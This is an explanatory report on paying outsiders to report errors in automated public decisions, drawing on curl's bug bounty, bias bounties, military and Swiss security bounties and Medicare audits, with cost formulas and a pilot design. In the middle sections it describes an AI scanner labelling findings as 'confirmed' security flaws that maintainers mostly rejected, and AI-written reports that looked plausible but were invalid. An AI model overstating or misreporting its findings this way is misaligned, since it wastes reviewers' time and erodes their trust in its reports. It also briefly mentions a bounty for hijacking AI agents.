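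The people in these studies were not judging a reported error, and someone who knows that a claimant has complained may already distrust the software. A scheme could test this by giving adjudicators the same planted reports and showing the software's answer to a random half of the adjudicators. It should also record each adjudicator's answers before and after seeing the software's, and count how often the second was worse.

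### How weak reports closed curl's bounty

Weak reports can overwhelm the people who check them before they make many mistakes. This happened to curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs in phones, cars and televisions. A small team led by its founder, Daniel Stenberg, maintains it. For several years the project paid for reports of security flaws through the bounty platform HackerOne.

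According to Stenberg in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* (2026), the team confirmed over 15% of the reports it received in earlier years but fewer than 5% from 2025, when the number of reports also doubled. If the team had confirmed 15% of 100 reports before and 5% of 200 after, valid reports would have fallen from 15 to 10 while invalid ones rose from 85 to 190.

The invalid reports had also become harder to reject because people were using AI to write long, detailed ones that seemed plausible for some time. When the team asked a question, some reporters pasted it into an AI system and sent back the answer. In one 16-hour period, curl received seven reports, none of which identified a security flaw. Stenberg closed the bounty in January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit poor reports.

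The project tried taking reports through the code-sharing site GitHub, then returned to HackerOne in March, apparently without rewards. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the confirmed share then recovered to about 15% or 16%, while the number of reports doubled again. Better AI tools are a more plausible explanation for this recovery than the removal of rewards. Nearly all the reports still showed signs of AI, and maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Linux and Firefox, described the same trend. Those projects are unlikely to have all closed a bounty at the same time.

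The number of good reports also became a problem for curl. Stenberg wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that by mid-2026 the team was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. For each real flaw, someone had to assess its importance, write a correction, find out when the fault began and publish a warning. The project stopped taking reports for all of July so that its maintainers could rest. Later in the year, Stenberg reported that 81 flaws had been confirmed since January (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). In its entire history up to May, curl had published 188.

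A benefit office could stop taking paid reports for a while, as long as claimants could still appeal and report urgent harm, but it can't stop correcting errors for a month. It should have enough staff to act on valid reports before it offers money for more.

Overload can also change the standard for accepting reports. Stenberg wrote in the autumn that he aimed to refuse more reports of flaws that harm no users, such as those that need an unlikely combination of settings. He had a good reason and announced the change publicly. An overworked benefit adjudicator might make a similar change without telling anyone, for example by dismissing underpayments of less than £10 a week. Planted reports would reveal this, because the adjudicator would start rejecting some that earlier colleagues had accepted.

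The curl team judges reports about its own program, which a benefit office should not do. Outsiders do have some control over the team's decisions. If the team refuses to register a real flaw, the reporter can appeal through the international system that numbers security flaws, and someone else may register it. Since 26 October 2026, the team has also assessed minor reports in public. Anyone can comment or object, and the team will reconsider if an objection is convincing.

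The team also reverses its own decisions. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, describes confirming a flaw and then deciding that it was only an ordinary bug. If a scheme paid on the first confirmation, its operators would sometimes have to ask for the money back.

### Three remedies for weak reports

| Remedy | What it could mean for benefit errors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction requirement | The reporter supplies a calculation or test that anyone can repeat | Organisations use it, but have not published a comparison with and without it |
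| Reputation limit | A new reporter may have only two reports open at once | A platform recommends it, and one trial suffered for lack of a limit |
| Automated sifting | Software finds duplicates and missing documents | AI scans of curl show that a person still has to confirm the results |

Reproducing a fault means making it happen again. On daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg asks reporters for a short explanation in their own words and a script that triggers the flaw. If they don't send a script, the curl team has to write one. In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, using the company's new scanning tool, reported one of the worst flaws found in curl for a long time and included everything needed to reproduce it. The team confirmed it within hours. This is only one case, but it suggests that good evidence matters more than whether AI found the flaw.

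Software that can answer the same question differently each time needs a looser rule. OpenAI pays for reports of ways outsiders can hijack its AI agents, but the harmful behaviour must recur at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. That threshold would be too high for a benefits chatbot, because a public body would want to know if the chatbot wrongly told even one in ten people that they couldn't claim. The scheme could instead ask for 50 attempts and pay if five or more went wrong.

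Maria's adviser couldn't reproduce the faulty match, because only the office can run it. The adviser can calculate the correct payment from her payslips, so the scheme should require that calculation and leave reproducing the match to the adjudicator. Reproducing a result also doesn't prove that it is wrong, as with the repeated choices in the Defense Department's contest.

A reputation limit lets people submit more reports as the scheme confirms their earlier ones. HackerOne told Computer Weekly that programmes need "stronger gating and filtering", but it sells these services, and the article gives no figures on how many good reports they turn away. The number could be large, because most reports to curl come from first-time reporters. A debt adviser may meet only one or two suitable cases a year, and so would also have a short record. The limit should therefore apply to the number of reports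 open at once, and everyone should start with at least one. Such a limit partly replaces a deposit, without asking claimants for money.

A limit on submissions would also have helped in a university trial described in *Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024). About 45 teams of students proposed improvements to a shared prediction model, and one team automated its proposals. It sent 3,137 of the 6,914 submissions, unintentionally leaving the other teams waiting in a long queue. The researchers advise limiting submissions per day and overall.

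Automated sifting can save time, but AI systems too often label flaws as confirmed. In May 2026 someone scanned curl's code with Anthropic's Mythos model, which listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of work, the curl team agreed with one. Three of the others were limits that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) covers a later scan with 45 findings. The team confirmed five as security flaws and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and one was wrong because it had the problem backwards.

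These tools were looking for flaws, not checking other people's reports, so the results are indirect evidence. They suggest that the hardest part to automate is judging whether a problem meets the standard for an error. The second scan was nearly always right that there was a problem, but usually wrong about whether it met the standard for a security flaw. Software that checks benefit files may similarly flag an unusual payment but be unable to determine whether the rules allow it.

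A public body could safely let software put reports in order, find possible duplicates and ask for missing papers. If the software also rejects reports, someone should read a random sample of the rejections. Suppose the software rejects 700 of 1,000 reports, and a person reads 100 of the rejected reports and finds one valid report. The best estimate is that the software rejected seven valid reports, but the true number could be as high as 38, so the office would need to read more of the rejections before relying on the software to make them.

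### Errors that affect a whole group

A reporter may claim that a model works badly for a whole group of people, such as claimants with irregular wages. An adjudicator can't confirm that by reading one file. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes an automatic test that requires the reporter to prove that a better model is possible.

Suppose a benefit office uses a model to predict which claims contain a mistake. It gives reporters some past cases with known results and keeps 10,000 others secret as held-out data for testing.

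1. The reporter submits a rule that defines the group, such as "wages vary by more than 30% from month to month", and a new model for people in that group.
2. The office runs the old and new models on the group's held-out cases and compares their error rates.
3. It multiplies the reduction in the group's error rate by the group's share of all cases. This gives the reduction in the overall error rate.
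4. If the overall reduction is above a published minimum, the office accepts the submission.
5. From then on, the office uses the new model for people in the group and the old one for everyone else.

In this example, the group is 8% of cases and its error rate falls from 30% to 18%. The overall error rate therefore falls by 0.96 percentage points:

0.08 × (30 − 18) = 0.96

| | Held-out cases | Wrong with the old model | Wrong with the new model |
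|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants with irregular wages | 800 | 240 | 144 |
| Everyone else | 9,200 | 1,760 | 1,760 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 1,904 (19.04%) |

The reporter has to submit a better model because a high error rate doesn't prove that anyone could do better. Face recognition, for instance, will always make more mistakes with blurred photographs. The held-out data prevents a reporter from picking out the cases the old model got wrong and calling them a group.

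Groups can overlap, so a new model for people with irregular wages might make predictions worse for young claimants, a group that an earlier reporter had helped. After each change, the office checks every previously accepted group. If the error rate for one of them has risen by more than a small margin, the office goes back to the earlier version of the model that worked best for that group.

#### Why the total payment has a limit

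The office can pay in proportion to the reduction in overall error. Every accepted submission lowers the error rate, which can't fall below zero. If the model starts with 20% of cases wrong and the office pays £10,000 for each percentage point, the submission in the example earns £9,600, and all the reporters together can't earn more than £200,000. If the office also requires each submission to improve the total by at least half a point, it can accept no more than 40 submissions.

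Unlike a flat payment for each wrong case, this caps what a public body spends on rewards. But it pays little for reducing errors that affect small groups. If a group is 0.5% of cases and its error rate falls from 40% to 10%, the overall rate falls by only 0.15 percentage points. That would earn £1,500, or nothing if the minimum reduction were half a point. The Algorithmic Justice League similarly criticised Twitter's scoring guide, which gave more points for harms that affected more people and so discouraged searches for harms to small groups such as trans people. The office could keep a separate fund for small groups.

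#### How much held-out data the test needs

Each time the office accepts or rejects a submission, the reporter learns something about the secret cases. After hundreds of attempts, someone could find a model that suits those cases by luck and works no better on new ones. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that the test can resist this if there are enough held-out cases. The number required is about

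65 × ln(2*U* ÷ *δ*) ÷ *ε*³

where *U* is the number of submissions, *δ* is the acceptable chance of failure and *ε* is the improvement the test must reliably detect. The number rises very slowly with *U*, so the office can accept many submissions. But it rises steeply as *ε* gets smaller. For 1,000 submissions, a 5% chance of failure and an improvement of one percentage point, the formula gives almost 690 million cases, far more than any benefit office has.

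The formula allows for the worst case, including reporters who deliberately exploit the office's answers, so a much smaller set may work well in practice. An office that uses a smaller set loses the guarantee, so it should limit the number of attempts and keep a second set of cases that it uses only once, to check the final model.

#### What the student trials found

In 2022 Globus-Harris and colleagues tried a simplified version with 83 undergraduates in 36 teams. Each team worked on its own copy of a model that made predictions from US census data. The most successful teams generally combined automated searches with their own ideas about which groups to examine. Teams that relied on algorithms alone reduced the error rate by less.

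One of the best teams made 15 accepted changes and cut the error rate from 27.96% to 16.68%. The first two changes, which gave men and women separate models, brought the rate down to 16.98%. The other 13, for groups such as estate agents and office clerks, together removed 0.3 percentage points. At £10,000 a point, the team would have earned about £110,000 for the first two changes and about £3,000 for the other 13.

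The students could see their results on the held-out data even when a change failed, so some of the improvement may have come from fitting their changes to those particular cases. The trial also offered no money, so it can't show whether a reward would attract capable people or how hard they would work.

The 2023 trial, in which one team flooded the queue, let 139 students work on a shared model as well as their own. It accepted only about 20 submissions to the shared model. These came from 11 teams, and one team made the first seven. The shared model beat the best team's own model by only about 0.01%. Excluding the team that flooded the queue, 25.8% of submissions for groups that students had chosen by hand succeeded, compared with 13.6% of automated submissions.

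The researchers suggest raising the reward as improvements get harder to find. An office that did this would have to calculate its spending limit from the highest rate it might pay.

Most debt advisers can't write a prediction model. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest a tool that would let someone pick out cases the model got wrong, and would then try to build both the group rule and the better model automatically. Neither trial tested such a tool. An adviser could also work with a programmer and share the reward.

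#### Why wrong labels defeat the method

The test needs a correct answer, or label, for every held-out case, and public bodies often take their labels from past decisions. For the software that underestimates home care for people with cerebral palsy, the labels might be the hours of care the agency granted. The software would then look accurate, because the agency followed it. If a reporter submitted a model that predicted the hours people actually needed, the test would count every corrected case as a new mistake and reject the model. A model that copied the old underestimates more closely would pass, and the scheme would pay for it.

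Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct a dataset that leaves out typical members of a group or lacks the facts needed to judge their cases. They don't discuss wrong labels in the same way, but the method can't correct those either, because its test only compares a model's answers with the labels. If a hiring model's labels were the choices of biased recruiters, the test would treat those choices as correct.

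The office therefore has to check the labels before it invites submissions. Independent adjudicators could decide a random 2,000 of the held-out cases again, without seeing the original results. If 8% of these cases involved claimants with irregular wages, the group would contain 160 cases, and the example's two models would get about 48 and 29 of them wrong. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference that large in a single submission, but 2,000 cases would be too few to detect a much smaller improvement or to judge hundreds of submissions.

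## Working out whether a scheme is worth its cost

A public body that sets up an error bounty could have spent the money on auditors, advice for people who want to appeal, or software repairs. To compare these options, it needs to know what each one costs per error found that would otherwise have been missed.

### The formula and an example

The cost per additional verified error is

(fixed cost + cost of checking all reports + rewards) ÷ additional errors

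The fixed cost is what the body spends even if nobody sends in a report, such as salaries, legal advice and secure access to records. The checking cost covers every report, including duplicates and hopeless ones. Rewards go only to people whose reported errors are verified.

The formula leaves out the money an office pays back to claimants. The office already owed Maria Lopes her £3,000 when her adviser reported the mistake. Counting such repayments as a cost would make a scheme look worse the more wrongly denied benefit it restored.

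Suppose a scheme has a fixed cost of £200,000 and receives 1,000 reports, which cost £40 each to check. Adjudicators verify 100 of them, and each earns £300:

(£200,000 + £40,000 + £30,000) ÷ 100 = £2,700

A scheme that costs £270,000 and finds 100 verified errors costs £2,700 per verified error. If half of those errors would have been found anyway, only 50 are additional, and each costs £5,400.

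If a random audit costs £100 per file and 2% of an office's decisions are wrong, finding one error takes 50 files on average and costs £5,000. More of the errors it finds are likely to be additional than with a bounty, because people who suspect a mistake are the most likely both to report it and to appeal, while an audit also covers people who suspect nothing. If 90% of the errors it finds are additional, each additional error costs about £5,560. The bounty costs about half as much as the audit per error found, but almost the same per additional error.

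An audit costs less per error found when errors are more common. At the error rates in the Universal Credit sample, 21% for overpayments and 2% for underpayments, an auditor would spend about £480 to find each overpayment and £5,000 to find each underpayment. A bounty is therefore unlikely to be cheaper than an audit for finding overpayments, but it might be for underpayments.

### What changes the result

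The table uses the same 1,000 reports and all the same prices as the example, but varies the validity rate and the share of verified errors that are additional.

| Validity rate | Total cost | 25% additional | 50% additional | 90% additional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £255,000 | £20,400 | £10,200 | £5,670 |
| 10% | £270,000 | £10,800 | £5,400 | £3,000 |
| 20% | £300,000 | £6,000 | £3,000 | £1,670 |

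Doubling the share of errors that are additional halves the cost per additional error. Doubling the validity rate cuts the cost by slightly less than half, because the scheme pays more rewards. The reward amount has much less effect: raising it from £300 to £600 adds only 11% to the total. If half the errors were additional, a fall in validity from 15% to 5%, roughly the fall seen at curl, would raise the cost per additional error from £3,800 to £10,200.

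The fixed cost makes up almost three-quarters of the total in the example, so a larger scheme can cost much less per error found. With 5,000 reports of the same quality, each additional error found would cost £2,200. But an office can't assume it will receive that many good reports.

Even 1,000 reports may be optimistic. If each report takes £40 of the reporter's time, reporters together put in £40,000 of work for £30,000 in rewards. The scheme is cheap partly because they bear this £10,000 loss, and some will stop reporting once they notice it. Raising the reward to £400, where reporters would break even, would increase the cost per additional error found to £5,600, slightly more than the audit's.

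One report that reveals the cause of an error can change the result more than any adjustment to the reward. Reading the other 399 files with Maria's kind of match, at £40 each, would add about £16,000 to the cost and find 99 more errors. If nobody would otherwise have found those 99, the scheme's cost per additional error would fall from £5,400 to about £1,920.

### What the ratio leaves out

The auditors could read 2,700 files for the £270,000 that the bounty cost. They would find about 54 errors, of which 49 would be additional. The bounty found 50. The audit would also show that between about 1.5% and 2.6% of all decisions were wrong, and the bounty can't provide such an estimate however much is spent on it. Medicare pays for the two jobs separately. *Recovery Auditing in Medicare Fee-For-Service for Fiscal Year 2016*, a report to Congress by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains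 that contractors find and correct wrong payments while another programme measures how common they are.

Audits can also miss large errors. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions underpaid an estimated 134,000 pensioners, in some cases since 1985. The department checked samples of its payments, but the underpayments in any one year were too small a share of its spending for the samples to reveal the problem. It began to investigate in 2020 after hearing from individual pensioners, and from a former pensions minister and a journalist who supplied example cases. People working with a largely manual system made most of the mistakes, so the case is evidence about the limits of sampling rather than about software.

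The later search for these pensioners shows why counting errors isn't enough. *State Pension underpayments* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2025) gives the results for three groups.

| Group | Cases reviewed per underpayment found | Average arrears | Arrears per case reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | 2.7 | £2,203 | £755 |
| Married | 6.8 | £5,553 | £786 |
| Widowed | 9.3 | £11,725 | £1,039 |

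If every review cost the same, reviewing the over-80s would have the lowest cost per error by a wide margin. But reviewing widowed pensioners restored the most money per case, because the department owed them much more. A scheme should therefore publish how much money it restores alongside its cost per error. It should also publish how many of the people affected had lost their income or home, since the same sum can matter far more to one person than to another.

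A successful scheme may also look worse each year under the formula. If officials take more care because outsiders are looking, or the office repairs a faulty rule, reporters will find fewer errors and the fixed cost per error found will rise. A random audit before the scheme starts and another afterwards can show whether the error rate fell.

A search for wrongful awards can also harm people whose awards were correct, by forcing them to find documents or live without a payment, as happened to thousands of genuine Child Benefit claimants in 2025. Corrections can also be wrong. The National Audit Office found that the complex rules and manual work behind the original pension errors had caused mistakes in the early corrections too. It also warned that staff might have falsely reassured some of the pensioners who got in touch. A scheme should count the correct decisions it disturbs and report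 them next to the errors it fixes.

### Estimating the errors nobody has found

Two independent teams can use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many errors they have both missed. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

Suppose two teams search the same set of files without sharing their results. After verification, team A has found 40 errors and team B has found 30, with 12 in common. Team B therefore found 12 of team A's 40 errors, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the errors in the files, its own 30 imply a total of 100:

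40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together, the teams found 58 different errors (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 remain. The overlap is small, so the estimate is rough. A standard method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 75 to 145 errors in total.

The calculation assumes that team B is no more likely to find an error if team A has found it. This is often untrue, because both teams are more likely to notice obvious errors. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. Suppose the files contain 80 obvious errors and 120 hidden ones that neither team can find. If each team finds half of the obvious errors, on average they will have 20 in common. They would then estimate a total of 80 errors (40 × 40 ÷ 20), when the true figure is 200.

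The estimate will instead be too high if the teams look for different things. If team A checks earnings and team B checks medical evidence, they will find few of the same errors. With only three errors in common instead of 12, the estimate would be 400.

Using a bounty's duplicate reports as the overlap would probably produce too low an estimate of the number of errors, because bounty hunters tend to go for the easiest ones. It is better to give the same task and the same files to two teams with different training, and to pay them per file. If an office has files with planted errors, it can also check whether one team's finds predict the other's.

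### What government security bounties cost

The nearest evidence on cost comes from governments that pay outsiders to find security flaws. The US Defense Department's Hack the Pentagon, the federal government's first bug bounty, ran from 18 April to 12 May 2016 and covered five public websites. According to the Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016), 1,410 people took part and sent 1,189 reports, of which 138 (11.6%) described valid and unique flaws. That share is close to the rate in the worked example. Many of the rejected reports were duplicates, according to Federal News Network.

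The department put the total cost at $150,000, or $1,087 per flaw. About half of that went to the hackers. FedScoop's *Pentagon expanding bug bounties after inaugural success* reports $71,200 in rewards.

The defense secretary, Ash Carter, said that hiring an outside firm for a security audit would have cost more than $1 million (Belfer Center's *Pentagon's First Bug Bounty Exceeded All Expectations* reprints his statement). This implies a saving of at least $850,000, but the department never hired the firm, so nobody knows what it would have found. If the firm had found the same 138 flaws, each flaw would have cost about $7,250. It would have needed to find 920 flaws to match the bounty's cost per flaw.

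A firm could also have worked through each website in turn and recorded which parts it had tested and found secure. The bounty didn't produce such a record, because bounty hunters report where they found a flaw but not everywhere they looked.

The $150,000 probably also leaves out some staff time. U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* calls it the "total contract cost" and describes daily calls between officials and a team on standby to fix flaws as they came in. If that work had cost another $200,000, each flaw would have cost about $2,540, still far below $7,250.

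The evidence that the flaws were additional is better, because the U.S. Digital Service reports that earlier security tests had missed all 138. But a new test by different people might have found some of them, so not all of them may have been additional.

Later bounties cost more. By October 2022 the department had run over 40, and Defense Digital Service's *Hack the Pentagon & Bug Bounty 101* (2022) told officials to expect to pay $250,000 to $800,000 for each. A public body therefore shouldn't base its budget on a pilot that tested five websites, though the higher prices don't show that the first estimate was wrong, because the later targets included internal networks and hardware.

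#### Does payment bring better reports?

For one week in July 2022, the department's Hack US scheme offered rewards through a channel that normally accepts reports of flaws without paying for them. According to DefenseScoop, the department wanted to see whether payment would produce more reliable findings with greater impact. It later announced that 267 people had sent 648 reports, of which it judged 349 actionable, and that it had paid $75,000 in bounties and $35,000 in bonuses. That comes to about $315 per actionable report, but only the more serious flaws qualified for a bounty, so many valid reports probably earned nothing. There seems to be no published figure for the total cost or for any saving over a contractor.

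In the paid week, 54% of reports were valid. The share was the same in the unpaid channel, where 31,835 of the 58,981 reports received between its launch and February 2026 were actionable, according to DoD Cyber Crime Center's *VDP BugBytes Feb 2026* (2026). The paid week brought in about five times as many reports as an average week, though some people may have saved up their findings for it. This is a crude comparison of one week with more than nine years, and it doesn't show whether the paid reports were more serious. For a benefit office, it suggests trying a well-run unpaid reporting channel before adding rewards.

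#### Later official figures

| Programme | Reports | Valid findings | Rewards | Rewards per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the Pentagon, 2016 | 1,189 | 138 (12%) | $71,200 | $516 |
| Hack the Marine Corps, 2018 | Not given | Over 150 | Over $150,000 | About $1,000 |
| Hack the Army 3.0 | Not given | 238 | Over $150,000 | Over $630 |
| Hack US, 2022 | 648 | 349 (54%) | $110,000 | $315 |
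| Swiss federal bounties, August 2022 to end of 2025 | 1,140 | 713 (63%) | 656,100 francs | 920 francs |
| Swiss Post's electronic voting system, July to September 2025 | 103 | 5, with 14 undecided | €4,500 | €900 |

The Marine Corps and Army figures come from the U.S. Marine Corps' *Hack the Marine Corps Bug Bounty Challenge Results Released* (2018) and the U.S. Army's *Latest Hack the Army bug bounty wraps up, increasing network security*. The other figures come from the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre's *Bug bounty programme* and Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025).

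The last column excludes staff and platform costs. These roughly doubled the cost of Hack the Pentagon, so the other programmes may have cost at least twice what they paid in rewards. The figure for the Defense Department's bias bounty, no more than about $137 in prize money per finding, also excludes these costs.

The validity rates range from about 5% to 63%, even though all of these schemes paid for flaws in software. Swiss Post's voting system had been through earlier bounties, which probably left fewer flaws to find. A benefit office therefore can't assume that its scheme will have the same validity rate as another.

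The workload can also change suddenly. The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre received 11 reports in the first three months of 2025 and 268 in the next three. An office that employed only enough adjudicators for the first quarter would have fallen months behind in the second.

#### Claims about harm avoided

Some claimed savings depend mostly on assumptions. A pilot programme for American defence contractors received over 1,000 reports and confirmed 403 flaws. Its director estimated that it saved $61 million, according to AFCEA, a defence technology association. The estimate uses an average cost of $4.3 million per security breach, so it implies that fixing the 403 flaws prevented about 14 breaches. If the fixes prevented only two, the saving would be under $9 million.

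A benefit scheme could make equally large claims by assigning a monetary value to each eviction it might have prevented. Its operators should publish how many prevented evictions they assume, and why, before they calculate a total.

Despite such estimates, Hack the Pentagon's future funding isn't settled. The Defense Digital Service, which ran it, no longer exists. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *DC3 Annual Report 2025* (2025) states that the centre has taken over the programme and has asked for money in the 2028 budget.

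#### Why a wrong decision costs more to confirm

An organisation can often check a report of a software flaw by trying to reproduce it. Swiss Post rejected 84 of its 103 reports because it couldn't reproduce them or they didn't describe a security flaw.

Nobody could have settled Maria's case that way, because the adjudicator first had to find out whose wages were on her record. If an adjudicator had spent an extra $200 worth of time checking each of Hack the Pentagon's 1,189 reports, the cost per valid finding would have risen from $1,087 to about $2,810.

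Hackers could also search the five websites from home, whereas a benefit scheme would have to pay for secure access to files before it received any reports. But a wrong decision may be worth more to fix than a minor software flaw, especially if it leads the office to hundreds of others.

### Costs in dispatch, welfare and hiring

A few searches found no published figure for the cost per verified wrong automated decision in dispatch, welfare or hiring. One may still exist, since an agency might have calculated it for an internal audit or published it under another name. Rough costs can be calculated for some related work, but none of that work measures the additional errors found by a bounty.

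More figures are available for welfare than for any other area. The Universal Credit reviews cost about £358 million and found errors in 243,600 claims, or roughly £1,470 for each claim with an error. These errors include claimants' own mistakes, and the savings claimed for the reviews don't account for what the reviews cost.

The search for underpaid pensioners was much cheaper per error, because the department already knew what had gone wrong. In 2021 it expected to spend £24.3 million on staff, and it eventually found 130,948 underpayments, which would make the cost about £186 for each one found. The true figure is probably higher, because the department had planned to review about 400,000 cases and its final totals for the three groups add up to almost 878,000, though some cases appear in more than one group. If the cost rose in proportion, each underpayment cost about £400 to find, which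 is still small compared with average arrears of more than £6,000.

In the 2016 financial year, Medicare's contractors corrected 380,229 bills, with an average error of $1,246. At the usual fees of 10.4% to 14.4%, a contractor would earn about $130 to $180 for correcting an average error. CMS reports that the programme returned $214 million after fees, administration and reversed findings, but this figure omits the government's costs at the third and fourth levels of appeal and what hospitals spent on answering the contractors.

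A scheme also can't calculate what it pays in fees per verified error until the appeals are over. Snell's *CMS releases FY2013 RAC report to Congress* reports that hospitals and other providers appealed 30.7% of the overpayment findings in 2013 and that 18.1% of the appealed claims were overturned. In 2010 and 2011 they had appealed only about 6%. A benefit scheme that published its costs after a few months could therefore count errors that a tribunal would later reject.

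The Danish review of deaths allows a very rough estimate of the cost for dispatch. If each of the three anaesthetists spent half an hour on each of the 152 patients and 16 hours in their two-day meeting, the work took 276 hours. At an assumed £100 an hour, it would cost £27,600, or about £1,530 for each of the 18 potentially preventable deaths, excluding the cost of linking the records.

Paired testing in hiring can't give a cost per wrong decision, because it doesn't identify which rejections were wrong. A public body can divide the cost of a test by the number of employers or systems tested, but it shouldn't compare the result with the cost per corrected benefit payment.

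### A pilot that could measure the difference

To measure how many errors would not have been found without a bounty, an office has to compare places with a bounty to similar places without one. Nobody can observe what would have happened to Maria without her adviser's report. The office could count the reporters who had already lodged an appeal, but it would miss those who would have appealed a month later.

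A government could assign 60 benefit offices by chance to three groups of 20:

- In the first group, outsiders can earn an error bounty.
- In the second, auditors read randomly chosen files, with the same total budget as the bounty.
- The third continues with its usual appeals and staff checks.

The main outcome should be the number of verified errors corrected in each office within 12 months, whoever found them. Adjudicators should apply the same written standard to all three groups, without knowing which group a case came from. If the scheme yields an average of 25 verified errors per bounty office, but those offices correct an average of only 12.5 more errors than the usual-practice offices, half of the errors found through the scheme would not have been corrected in that time without it.

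A larger pilot can measure a scheme's effect more precisely. If the number of corrected errors per office normally has a standard deviation of five, a pilot with 20 offices in each group can measure the average difference between the groups to within about 3.2 errors per office.

| | Small bounty | Larger bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Reports across the 20 offices | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Verified errors | 100 | 500 |
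| Total cost | £270,000 | £550,000 |
| Additional errors per office | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Likely range for all 20 offices | 0 to 114 | 186 to 314 |
| Cost per additional error | £2,370 or more, with no upper limit | About £1,750 to £2,960 |

In the worked example, this pilot couldn't show whether the small bounty had found any additional errors. A government that expected so few reports would need to include many more offices in its pilot or adjust for each office's results in earlier years. Otherwise it might spend £270,000 and learn very little about the scheme's value.

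If all 60 offices use the same software, a report from one may lead to a repair that helps the others. The usual-practice offices would then improve too, and the comparison would understate the bounty's benefit. The government shouldn't delay a repair to protect the experiment. It should record the repair and estimate its effect separately, by searching for every decision the fault had affected. Advisers can also have clients in several offices, so it may be better to assign whole regions to each group than to split neighbouring offices between them.

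Other outcomes should include the money restored, the number of people who had lost their income, the hours staff spent and the number of correct decisions changed by mistake. To see whether the bounty made officials more careful, auditors could read 50 random new decisions from every office at the end. At £100 per file, that would cost £300,000. With an error rate of 2%, they would find only about 20 errors in each group, which is enough to detect a large change but not a small one.

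The government should publish the outcomes it will measure and the stopping rules before the first report arrives. It might stop accepting new reports if the oldest one has waited more than six weeks, if adjudicators get more than 10% of planted reports wrong, or if anyone leaks a claimant's file. It should still correct errors already reported. A good first month isn't a reason to end the pilot early, since the easiest errors may come in first and people may have been saving up reports.

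Most countries have too few dispatch centres for this design. A centre could instead divide past weeks into two groups at random. Reviewers would use hospital records to choose calls from one group and pick calls at random from the other. The calls are already over, so the comparison would not affect patients. It would show which method finds more errors for the same money, but not whether the reviews make dispatchers more careful.
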